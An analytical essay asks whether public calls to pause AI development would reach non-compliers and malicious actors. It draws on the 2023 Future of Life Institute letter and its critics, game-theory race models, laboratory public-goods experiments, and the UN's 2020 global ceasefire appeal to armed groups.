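# Would a public call to pause AI development affect malicious actors who ignore it?

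## The objection that only cooperative developers would stop

A public call to pause AI development is an open letter, essay or statement that asks developers or governments to stop or slow some kind of AI work. Such a call binds nobody by itself. At most, it leads to a pause, a temporary halt or slowdown in the development of more capable AI, which companies can adopt voluntarily or governments can require by law. Since 2023, critics have repeatedly objected that responsible developers would stop while the most dangerous actors would continue. The objection remains current. When the heads of several leading AI companies supported a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump replied that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

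A call to pause could affect a malicious actor, such as a terrorist, in two ways. It might change what he wants to do. It might also limit what he is able to do, if companies then halt their work or governments restrict chip sales. He could end up with weaker tools even if he never read the call and his intentions stayed the same.

### The letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it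 performs well on large amounts of data. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute.

The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The signatories wanted the laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts. They did not want AI research in general to end. They also wanted regulators to track "large pools of computational capability", which could matter a good deal to someone who ignored the other requests.

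By 5 May 2023 the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Yi Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The count on its *Open Letters* page later reached 31,810. The companies did not pause, and a year later Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that if anything they had sped up.

### What the critics said

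Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters that he didn't understand "who they're saying could stop", or whether every country in the world would agree to stop (Rigby, 2023). By May he was arguing that a pause could backfire. He told ABC that pausing only "the good guys" while everyone else continues means "you're probably hurting yourself" (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*). He worried about AI-driven cyberattacks if the bad guys got ahead. On whether he could guarantee that the good guys would be the ones to build the more powerful systems, he said, "If you stop the good guys you can guarantee it won't happen."

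The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman tweeted that a six-month shutdown "gives the bad guys six more months to catch up", and compared it to delaying the Manhattan Project while the Nazis worked on a bomb (Fox Business, *AI pause gives 'bad guys' time to catch up, Bill Ackman says*). Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, said a pause "will simply benefit China" and that he preferred to get everyone together to discuss guardrails (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, made much the same argument: "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas" (DefenseScoop, 2023, *Pentagon CIO and CDAO*).

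Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters in 2023 that he considered AI an existential risk, but in the same interview he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", according to Fortune (2023). BigDATAwire (2023) quotes the two reasons he gave CNN for not signing: "if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't", and "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it." MIT Sloan reported that he thought stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it. Printed versions of the CNN interview differ by one word. In KTVZ's text, Hinton doubts that "we can stop the progress", while Bove has "should", so it is unclear whether he thought a pause would be futile or wrong. His other remarks that month support both readings. "Utterly unrealistic" fits "can", but in a tweet of 5 May, which Fortune quotes, he wrote that AI had so much possible benefit that "we should continue to develop it".

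Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary on a possible US government moratorium, made the most detailed argument about enforcement. The author expected the government to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and saw no easy way to list who should certify. Unless a whistleblower came forward, breaches would be "nearly impossible to detect". Uranium and centrifuges are scarce, hard to handle and have few other uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have many lawful uses. An American moratorium would also have no force abroad, so the United States would fall behind.

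### The institute's reply

The Future of Life Institute responded to critics of its open letter nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models. It answered the worry about other countries by arguing that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and that nobody wins by being first to build an uncontrollable system. It also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent.

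The first claim contradicts the Brookings commentary less than it seems to. Computing power is widespread, but in 2023 only a few actors, mostly American, had enough for a frontier training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a similar argument, that a short domestic pause could take advantage of the concentration of frontier development in the United States. This concentration doesn't help against a small actor who can do harm without a frontier training run.

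The claim about six months is harder to defend, because the institute conceded on the same page that the governance measures it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause short enough to be safe from rivals was therefore too short for its purpose, and defending a longer one would require a different answer to Ackman.

### Three conclusions, and what each one needs

Most of the critics left a step in their argument unstated. The blogger Scott Alexander supplied it in *Pause For Thought*, his summary of a debate on pausing among people who mostly took the danger seriously. He wrote that the "companies that care most about AI safety are most likely to obey", so a pause hurts the careful companies "for no gain" unless somebody enforces it on non-cooperators too.

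1. A public call binds nobody, so each developer chooses whether to stop.
2. Cooperative developers, meaning those that would honour a pause at least if their main rivals did, are the likeliest to stop.
3. Malicious actors want what more capable AI would give them, and a call gives them no reason to want it less.
4. So if anyone stops, it will be cooperative developers, while malicious actors carry on.

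The first premise is true by definition, and the second is plausible. The third is an empirical claim about people few have studied with this question in mind. Critics draw at least three conclusions from line 4, and each needs further support even if the third premise is true.

One claim is that the call does not affect malicious actors. If this means only that their intentions stay the same, it repeats premise 3. If it means that their progress is also unaffected, it needs the further premise that this progress does not depend at all on what cooperative developers publish, sell or release, or on what governments do in response to the call. Gates, Ackman and Schmidt did not argue for that premise, which is a strong one.

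The objection also concludes that a pause is useless if only cooperative developers stop. That follows only if malicious actors are the only danger worth pausing for. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute letter feared the leading laboratories, which were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". Anyone who shares that fear gains something when those laboratories stop, even if malicious actors don't, though how much depends on who continues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, starts from the view that any actor building a superintelligence, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone. On that view, a partial pause would only delay the danger, so the draft provides for global enforcement.

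The claim that a pause would do harm depends on three assumptions. Developers who ignore the pause must gain enough ground to matter. Everyone else's protection must depend on responsible developers having stronger AI, as Gates assumed when he said that "You definitely want the good guys to have strong AI". And the harm from losing ground must outweigh the benefit of any safety work the pause makes possible. How much ground others gain depends on the size of the lead. *Pause For Thought* gives a deliberately simplified example: if the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West can pause for 1.9999 years and still get there first. Alexander added that perhaps nobody knows how large the lead is, or can tell when dangerous AI is about to arrive.

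Whether a pause would close the gap between developers also depends on whom it binds. Ackman feared that rivals who ignored a pause would catch up. In 2026 David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, complained to NPR that an industry-wide freeze, which his institute would have to obey, would keep its model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

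The conclusions are also in tension. Anyone who thinks a pause would be harmful because it would spur outsiders to work faster accepts that a call to pause can affect people who ignore it.

### Who would carry on

"Bad guys" covers a lot of people. Schmidt, Hinton and Sherman meant foreign states, mostly China, while Gates's remark about cyberattacks could apply to almost anyone. It helps to call anyone who continues despite a pause a "non-complier", whatever their motive, and to reserve "malicious actor" for a non-complier who intends harm.

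A rival state and its laboratories need not be malicious. Chinese officials might refuse to stop for the reason Sherman gave, that the other side won't. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of restraint between two countries, treats that shared fear as the reason a mutual agreement is worth having. Governments can sign such agreements, so a rival state is a very different problem from a gang. Debates often overlook this difference. In a dialogue from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), one speaker proposes a transparent, mutually enforceable pause with China, and the other immediately objects that America can't pause unilaterally. Some agreements may also be easier to reach than others. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons is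 the most feasible deal with authoritarian governments, and that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be much harder.

A reckless company doesn't intend harm but continues development anyway, for profit or because it thinks the danger is small. It has an address, customers and a government that can fine it. But refusing a voluntary pause doesn't prove that a company is reckless, because it may still accept the idea of a law. According to Prakash, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, said in 2023 that he would not comply with the letter and favoured regulation instead.

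AI development could also continue in secret inside a country that has agreed to stop. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that governments might sign a treaty "while covertly continuing AI research", and that illegal laboratories might rent hardware abroad to escape notice. Open refusal and concealment call for different remedies, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, lists uneven participation and underground development as separate ways a moratorium could go wrong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that states are unlikely to have large secret facilities now, but warns that this may change.

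Criminal and terrorist groups, the malicious actors most people picture, are the least likely to train a frontier model. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, argues in a preview copy of *Mitigating pause failures* that non-state actors could not secretly gather the resources to train a human-level system until at least a decade after the big companies could. PauseAI gives no calculation to support this guess. But criminals and terrorists have little need to train a model, because they can use an open-weight one, whose trained parameters the developer has published. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model or strip out its safeguards. What these groups can do therefore depends heavily on what other people release.

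### How a call might still reach them

A public call to pause would most directly influence developers through reputation and norms. The Future of Life Institute believed that laboratory leaders would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Its letter lists human cloning and changes to the human germline among the technologies that society has halted, and a scientist who pursues them anyway risks his standing among colleagues. Companies and governments can also care about their standing, but a group already operating outside the law would seem to have less to lose.

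A pause by the leading developer may slow followers who never hear of the call, though it would not stop them, because they would have less to copy. Followers learn from the leader's published research and can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. If the leader stops producing stronger models, this source of progress runs out. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted, and it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's knowledge. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Gan took the six and 12 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and derived the 81% by fitting his model to them. When he gives the follower as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the pause the letter proposed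 and would prove Ackman right.

Governments can also withhold inputs, above all chips. Participants in the debate that Alexander summarised broadly agreed that a working pause would require states to monitor high-performance chips at home and ban their export to governments that did not join. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a "pause button" that combines technical limits on large training runs, hardware tracing, and regulators who can act on what they find. These controls do not depend on persuading malicious actors. But developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. At the rate assumed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the size of chip cluster that inspectors would need to watch shrinks by a factor of three every year, until ordinary consumer computers are powerful enough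 to fall within it.

Detection and punishment can limit a group's ability to develop AI during a pause, and a group that expects to be caught may not start. PauseAI concedes that a ban might drive development underground. It proposes to track sales of AI chips and to punish countries that break the treaty, first with economic sanctions and in extreme cases with military force. Hinton and the Brookings author doubted that anyone would notice a breach. If they are right, the threat of punishment would not deter violators.

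A call to pause may also reach malicious actors and make matters worse. Belrose predicted in *AI pause will likely backfire* that governments outside a pause would invest heavily in AI to get ahead during it, and that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to laboratories there. She was reasoning from incentives, since there had been no AI pause to observe. A cruder worry is that people who want to do harm could learn from a public warning which technology to look at. In defending its letter, the Future of Life Institute mentioned that researchers had shown in 2022 how a model for finding medicines could generate new biochemical weapons. That finding was already public, so repeating it probably taught people little. A terrorist in 2026 would hardly learn anything from a general warning that AI is powerful, but might learn something from one that names a particular misuse and hints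 at how far along it is.

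## What models and laboratory games say about a party that will not stop

Whether a developer stops when asked depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theorists study such choices with simplified games in which each player's result depends on both players' moves. Two of these games fit the dispute over a pause, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether a public call can achieve anything.

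### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, carrying on is the better choice whatever the other player does. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's result first and B's second.

| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A carries on** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by carrying on and only 3 by stopping. If B carries on, A gets 2 by carrying on and only 1 by stopping. B faces the same payoffs, so both carry on and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped. A public call alone doesn't change this, because a player who believes every word of it and trusts the other to stop still does better by carrying on. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine, or the prospect of facing the same rival again and being worse off later for carrying on now.

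The assurance game, which game theorists also call the stag hunt, differs in one respect: each player likes a joint stop best of all.

| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A carries on** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now wants to stop if B stops and to carry on if B carries on, so a joint stop and a joint race are both stable. Which one they end up in depends on trust. If we treat the ranks as payoffs, A should stop once it thinks B is more likely than not to stop. If stopping alone were worse for A, say −3 instead of 1, A would have to be more than 83% sure that B would stop. A public call can supply some of that confidence, especially if B signs it publicly. But if most laboratories ignore the call, that is public evidence that they are not stopping, which can weaken A's confidence.

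It isn't obvious which game AI developers are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The Future of Life Institute believed that laboratory leaders would welcome a pause if they all paused together, which would make their situation a stag hunt.

A malicious actor fits neither table, because he carries on whatever anyone else does. If B in the assurance game is such an actor and A knows it, A carries on too, since 2 beats 1. This is the strictest form of the 2023 objection, that one known refuser is enough to make everyone else unwilling to stop. But the argument depends on the 1 in the top right-hand cell, which makes stopping alone A's worst outcome. If B is far behind, or if A mainly fears what A itself is building, A may do better to stop alone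 than to race.

### When both sides fear the same disaster

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) explored that possibility in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a model of two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The best choice depends on how far apart the two states are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain everyone is that superintelligence can be built, and how bad it would be to lose control of it. Losing control would harm both states, whichever one caused it, and that harm can exceed the value of winning.

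If losing control would do enough harm, both states pause out of self-interest. If that harm is small compared with the fear of a rival's victory, both race, and they are most tempted to do so when they are nearly level. Under other conditions, the states are in an assurance game and need to trust each other. The last case, "Subversion", matters most for a party that will not stop. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A state can therefore have a selfish reason to pause even when it knows its rival will carry on.

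A public call could move states from one of these regions to another, because they act on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing the 2023 letter, later statements by experts, and opinion polls. This is weak evidence about governments, since a defence ministry may not share the views of the public, 43% of whom were at least somewhat concerned about extinction in one poll. The paper is also a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

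A worse obstacle here is that the laggard gives up racing only when racing has become "a suicide mission". That is a good reason for a state to stop, but a poor one for a group whose members are willing to die, and no reason for someone who wants the catastrophe.

### How many racers, and what they know

An older model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), has *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

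Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing only its own level of safety.

The reasoning is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny ε improves its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With more teams, each one is less likely to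 win, so it has less to lose by reducing safety.

The formulas allow a comparison. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster comes out as follows.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the figures for five teams to 20%, 44% and 45%. Surprisingly, information does harm, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks, whereas one that knows it is far ahead can be safe and still win. But adding teams makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

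If a public call persuades some teams to drop out, *n* falls, and the danger falls too in most versions of the model. The model's teams all follow the same rule, so it makes no difference which ones leave. In practice, the careful teams would leave first, as Scott Alexander pointed out, and the average recklessness of those still racing would rise.

The result about information also raises a problem for the 2023 letter, which asked for a "public and verifiable" pause, because an inspector who confirms that a laboratory has stopped might also reveal how far it had got. But an inspector could in principle check whether a computer cluster is idle without learning what its owner's best model can do.

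Armstrong and colleagues left out teams with an enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. This excludes some of the people the critics worry about. A terrorist might even value the disaster for its own sake, and would then spend nothing on safety, regardless of how many rivals he had or what he knew about them.

### Promises with penalties

Developers could also commit themselves to working safely. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies pairs of developers who choose between safe and unsafe work in each round of a race. Safe work costs extra, and in the main example unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. The race lasts 100 rounds on average and ends in a prize far larger than the income from any single round. A developer who wins by taking risks may suffer a disaster and lose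 everything.

At that speed, the formulas divide the races into three zones. If the probability of disaster is below 33%, unsafe work is better for the developers as a group, and they choose it. Above 78%, they choose safety without any encouragement. In between, everyone would be better off if all developers worked safely, but they still cut corners. Punishing all unsafe work helps in this middle zone, but it also suppresses useful risk-taking where the danger is low.

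Under the proposed alternative, each developer may promise before the race to work safely, and the promise takes effect only if both agree. If one then breaks it, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that never promised goes unpunished. The model follows a population of 100 players who copy whichever strategies earn the most, with occasional random changes, to calculate which strategies would prevail.

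In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful players made the promise, kept it with anyone else who made it, and punished cheats. With a partner who refused to promise, they worked unsafely. This last habit is essential because a refuser then never races against somebody who has slowed down. If punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some promise-breakers survived. The results were broadly the same when an institution did the punishing instead of the players.

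The refuser in this model loses his advantage because everyone races against him, so neither he nor his partner develops AI safely. Safety spreads only because later players see that refusers do badly and copy someone else. A profit-seeking company might well learn this way, but a malicious actor has no reason to copy developers who earn more than he does, since he isn't after the same rewards. A public call is also weaker than the promise Han and colleagues modelled, because someone who signs an open letter and then carries on usually faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

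### Spending a lead

A leader that can safely stop alone still has to decide when and for how long. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", which the leading laboratory would begin just before dangerous AI arrives and end before its rivals catch up. The argument for waiting is that alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, goes better when researchers have advanced models to experiment on. Pausing too early also lets better chips accumulate. When the pause ends, developers can use them all at once, and capabilities may jump instead of rising gradually.

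Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly expects safety work to progress fastest in the weeks and months after a developer first has the dangerous system. He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends on its own once a competitor catches up.

How much lead such a pause uses up depends on the follower's speed. For example, if a leader is 7 months ahead and pauses for 6 months, its remaining lead in months is 7 minus 6 times the follower's speed during the pause, as a fraction of the follower's usual speed.

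| Follower's speed while the leader stands still | Lead left after 6 months | Pause after which the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 month | 7 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 14 months |
| 30% | 5.2 months | about 23 months |

The pause and the initial lead are the same in every row. The results differ because of spillover, the share of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's work. A follower that does all its own research keeps its usual speed when the leader stops. One that gets half its progress from the leader slows to about half speed once it has used up what the leader had already released. Papers and models that are already public remain available during a pause, so a short pause might end before the follower slows down at all.

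In these terms, the follower in Gan's economic model averages 50% of its usual speed, or 136% if it has as much computing power as the leader. At 136%, the follower in the illustration would be more than a month ahead of the leader after six months.

The leader also has to know how large its lead is. If it believes it leads by seven months but actually leads by four, a six-month pause against a follower working at full speed leaves it two months behind. In 2026, Bostrom thought it was unclear who was ahead, and he put any lead at a few months. A lead that small leaves room for a short pause if the developer accepts some chance of losing first place, but hardly any room for a long one.

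These numbers apply to a follower that trains its own models. For a criminal group that relies on open-weight models, a pause matters only if it changes when a developer releases a stronger one.

### One defector among many

A pause becomes more fragile as it depends on more developers, because any one of them may break it. Suppose that each of *n* capable actors has a 5% chance of defecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one defects is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five actors and 92% for fifty. To keep the figure near 23% with fifty actors, each actor's chance of defecting would have to fall to about 0.5%, a tenth of the original.

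The 5% chance of defection is invented, and the calculation assumes for convenience that developers decide independently. In an assurance game, developers watch each other, and one defection makes the next more likely. If each developer's overall chance of defecting stays at 5%, this linkage makes it more likely that nobody defects, and also more likely that many defect together. The calculation still gives a fair idea of why the number of developers matters so much, and why the Future of Life Institute stressed how few could train frontier models in 2023.

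If one of the fifty is a malicious actor who is certain to carry on, the chance of a defection is 100%, no matter how reliable the other forty-nine are. So it matters whether a malicious actor is capable, because a group that cannot train a dangerous model doesn't count towards *n*, however determined it is.

### Arguments that a pause would misfire

Nora Belrose predicted that governments outside a pause would invest more, which could also raise the follower's speed. In the illustration above, the follower would have to exceed about 117% of its usual speed to overtake the leader within six months.

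Her argument is about safety as well as speed. According to the list that *Pause For Thought* quotes from her essay, illegal laboratories would care less about safety than the legal ones they replaced. The careless researchers she expected to join laboratories abroad could do so remotely. Legal companies would exploit loopholes in the law's definition of a frontier model, and cheaper, smaller hardware would make the rules harder to enforce every year. Progress elsewhere would set a deadline for the countries that had paused, and as it approached they would come under pressure to end the pause abruptly.

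David Manheim, another participant in the debate, replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. He cited arms control agreements and the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Belrose thought most such treaties fail and that a successful one on AI would require some degree of global tyranny. Manheim's examples show that a ban can be useful without being perfect, but they don't settle the question for AI, because hardly anyone stood to gain great wealth or a military advantage from cloning people.

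Belrose is surely right that some work would move. But the move would make the world more dangerous only if the displaced work were capable enough to do more harm than the legal work it replaced. A hidden laboratory with a few hundred chips may be far more reckless than a leading company but still unable to build anything comparable. Her argument is much stronger if the same researchers move to a country with large data centres.

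Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, and several concern people who refuse to stop. Work might continue underground or shift to "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". An exemption for national security might push the work into the military. The campaign might convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify their competition. An international agreement might turn into a prisoner's dilemma in which some parties cheat. A pause would also prolong the time the world is exposed to existing AI without the more advanced AI that might have helped defend against it.

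Underground work, military exemptions and cheating can be treated as failures to pause, and so as reasons for a broader pause with better enforcement, but only up to a point. Bostrom also warns that strict enforcement could create a powerful apparatus of control, and that a pause no one could escape could become permanent. Since a looser pause moves more work to the people least likely to be careful and a stricter one puts a greater burden on everyone else, a supporter of a pause has to say how strict it should be.

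Gates made a similar point about existing dangers when he said that the good guys should have strong AI. His argument is correct if advanced AI helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more, or if criminals soon obtain the same models as everyone else, a pause reduces the danger from misuse. The answer may well differ between hacking, where defenders can patch software quickly, and biological weapons, where distributing a vaccine takes much longer than spreading a virus.

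Another item on the list is that people who call for a pause lose credibility if nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows. Something like this could have happened after 2023. But in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies supported a slowdown, so the failure of the first letter evidently did not discredit the idea for good. Bostrom himself allows that an unsuccessful call might increase funding for safety work or encourage the world to prepare.

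Bostrom's list of possible misfires also doesn't depend on the rest of his paper, which asks when superintelligence would be best for people alive today. His models mostly favour moving quickly to the point where such a system exists and then pausing briefly. Haggstrom objected strongly in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out future generations and people's actual preferences, and that Bostrom says nothing about asking the world's population for its consent. Those are serious objections to his timetable, but they don't affect the list, since a pause could drive work underground whether or not future generations count.

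### What people do in laboratory games

Economists have tested how people respond to those who refuse to cooperate by paying volunteers to play public-goods games. In the usual version, each member of a group receives some money and can keep it or put it into a common project. A contribution benefits the group as a whole but returns less to the contributor than they put in, so a selfish player contributes nothing and benefits from what the others give. A pause loosely resembles this game, because a developer who stops makes a sacrifice for a benefit that everyone shares, including those who carry on.

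In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would contribute to a group project for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. The answers were binding for one member of each group, chosen at random, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing, whatever the others gave.

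The conditional cooperators are the people a public call could influence, because it might change what they expect of others. Free riders don't respond to the call, and by contributing nothing they lower the average, which leads the conditional cooperators, half of the players, to contribute less. In repeated games of this kind, contributions usually start at a moderate level and then fall.

Fehr and Gächter showed in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) that punishment can reverse that decline. They put 240 students into groups of four and, in half of the rounds, let them pay to punish each other, with each unit spent costing the target three. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could build a reputation or profit later from punishing a partner. More than four-fifths of the students still punished somebody at least once. Roughly three-quarters contributed at least 15 of their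 20 units in the last round with punishment, while roughly three-quarters contributed five or less in the last round without it.

Promises alone can help too, but less reliably. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner gave groups of eight access to a shared resource that yielded less when people overused it. When players had plenty to invest and could not talk, they obtained about 21% of the best possible return. One non-binding discussion raised this to about 55%, and repeated discussions raised it to about 73%. Fines without discussion produced about 37%, but only 9% after subtracting the cost of the fines. Groups that could talk and chose to adopt fines reached about 90% after those costs.

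These results are encouraging for a call addressed to cooperative developers. Non-binding talk changed people's behavior, and it had a larger effect when the group could enforce its agreements. However, the players all wanted a good return from the resource, so they had a shared interest in reaching an agreement.

Only one experiment comes close to the AI case. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies in a technological race, and analysed data from 338 of them. The participants played in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, and the company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units.

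The company that won could still lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner that had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Both of the study's preregistered predictions failed. Participants did not play significantly safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The opponent's behaviour did predict their choices. When a participant had just played safe and was level in the race, an unsafe move by the opponent was associated with nearly twice the odds of the participant playing unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant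 in only one of the two fullest analyses. These patterns are suggestive at best, because they were found after the original predictions had failed and because each move depended on everything that came before it.

They still fit the assurance game quite well. Many participants seem to have raced because the other side was racing, and such a rival might slow down if it saw the leader slow down. But nobody in the experiment could stop the race, and nobody asked the participants to. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments test a coordinated slowdown. The Future of Life Institute funded one of the two to work on the subject and had also supported his earlier work on commitments.

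None of the participants in these experiments is a good substitute for a malicious actor, and the students are a particularly poor one. A student who contributes nothing wants more money, like a company that ignores a pause for profit, so a large enough fine will change his mind. A terrorist who wants to kill people may accept losing money, or his life, to do it. Such people are also very rare, so experiments that measure what most of 44 or 240 volunteers do provide little evidence about them.

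Punishment is easier in laboratory games than in the real world. The experimenter knows exactly what everyone contributed, tells the other players, and takes each fine directly from the offender's earnings. The offender can't hide his contribution, leave the group or threaten the person who fined him, but someone who builds a weapon in secret can try all three.

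## Public appeals made to armed groups and criminals

Armed groups and criminal gangs are a better guide than student volunteers to how a malicious actor might react to a public call, because they already break the law, often at the risk of their lives. Outsiders have sometimes asked such groups to stop fighting during a pandemic, to stop attacking hospitals' computers, or to stop using landmines. None of these appeals closely resembles a call to pause AI development, but together they give some idea of who responds and why.

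### The global ceasefire appeal of 2020

On 23 March 2020, twelve days after the World Health Organization described Covid-19 as a pandemic, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for an immediate ceasefire in every conflict in the world. He had no means of enforcing it. According to the United Nations, 179 member states supported the appeal by 23 June, though some reserved the right to continue counter-terrorism operations. The Security Council did not endorse it until 1 July.

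ACLED, a project that records political violence, reviewed the responses seven weeks after the appeal in *Call Unanswered* (2020). It covered the 43 countries with at least 50 violent events that year. In ten of them, at least one party welcomed the appeal, declared a ceasefire or agreed to one. Parties in Libya and Thailand made similar statements independently of the appeal, and in the other 31 countries nobody took a step towards a ceasefire. The ten include Afghanistan, Indonesia and Ukraine, where the response went no further than an offer or a statement of support. In the remaining seven, at least one party declared or extended a ceasefire.

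The table follows ACLED's account of six armed groups.

| Group | What it announced | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Liberation Army (ELN), Colombia | One month's ceasefire from 1 April | One clash, with a rival gang; the ELN then refused a permanent ceasefire | The government had just appointed two former members as peace mediators |
| New People's Army, Philippines | Ceasefire from 26 March, later extended to 30 April | Fighting dipped for a week, then rose above its earlier level | The government had declared its own ceasefire first |
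| Communist Party of India (Maoist) | Ceasefire offer on 5 April | Violence stayed about the same | Police patrols had pulled back, which gave the rebels a chance to regroup |
| Syrian Democratic Forces | Defensive action only, from 24 March | Activity stayed low but did not stop | Activity had been low since December |
| Southern Cameroons Defense Force | 14 days' ceasefire from 22 March | Violence in the region continued | Violence was already falling, and the largest rebel group refused to join |
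| BRN, Thailand | Halt on 3 April unless attacked | No separatist violence until a police raid on 30 April | The lull had begun two weeks before the announcement |

The ELN kept its promise most clearly, but it also had a political reason to make one. The Cameroonian group's ceasefire is also a doubtful success. The UN presented it as a response to the appeal, but according to ACLED, the group declared it a day before Guterres spoke.

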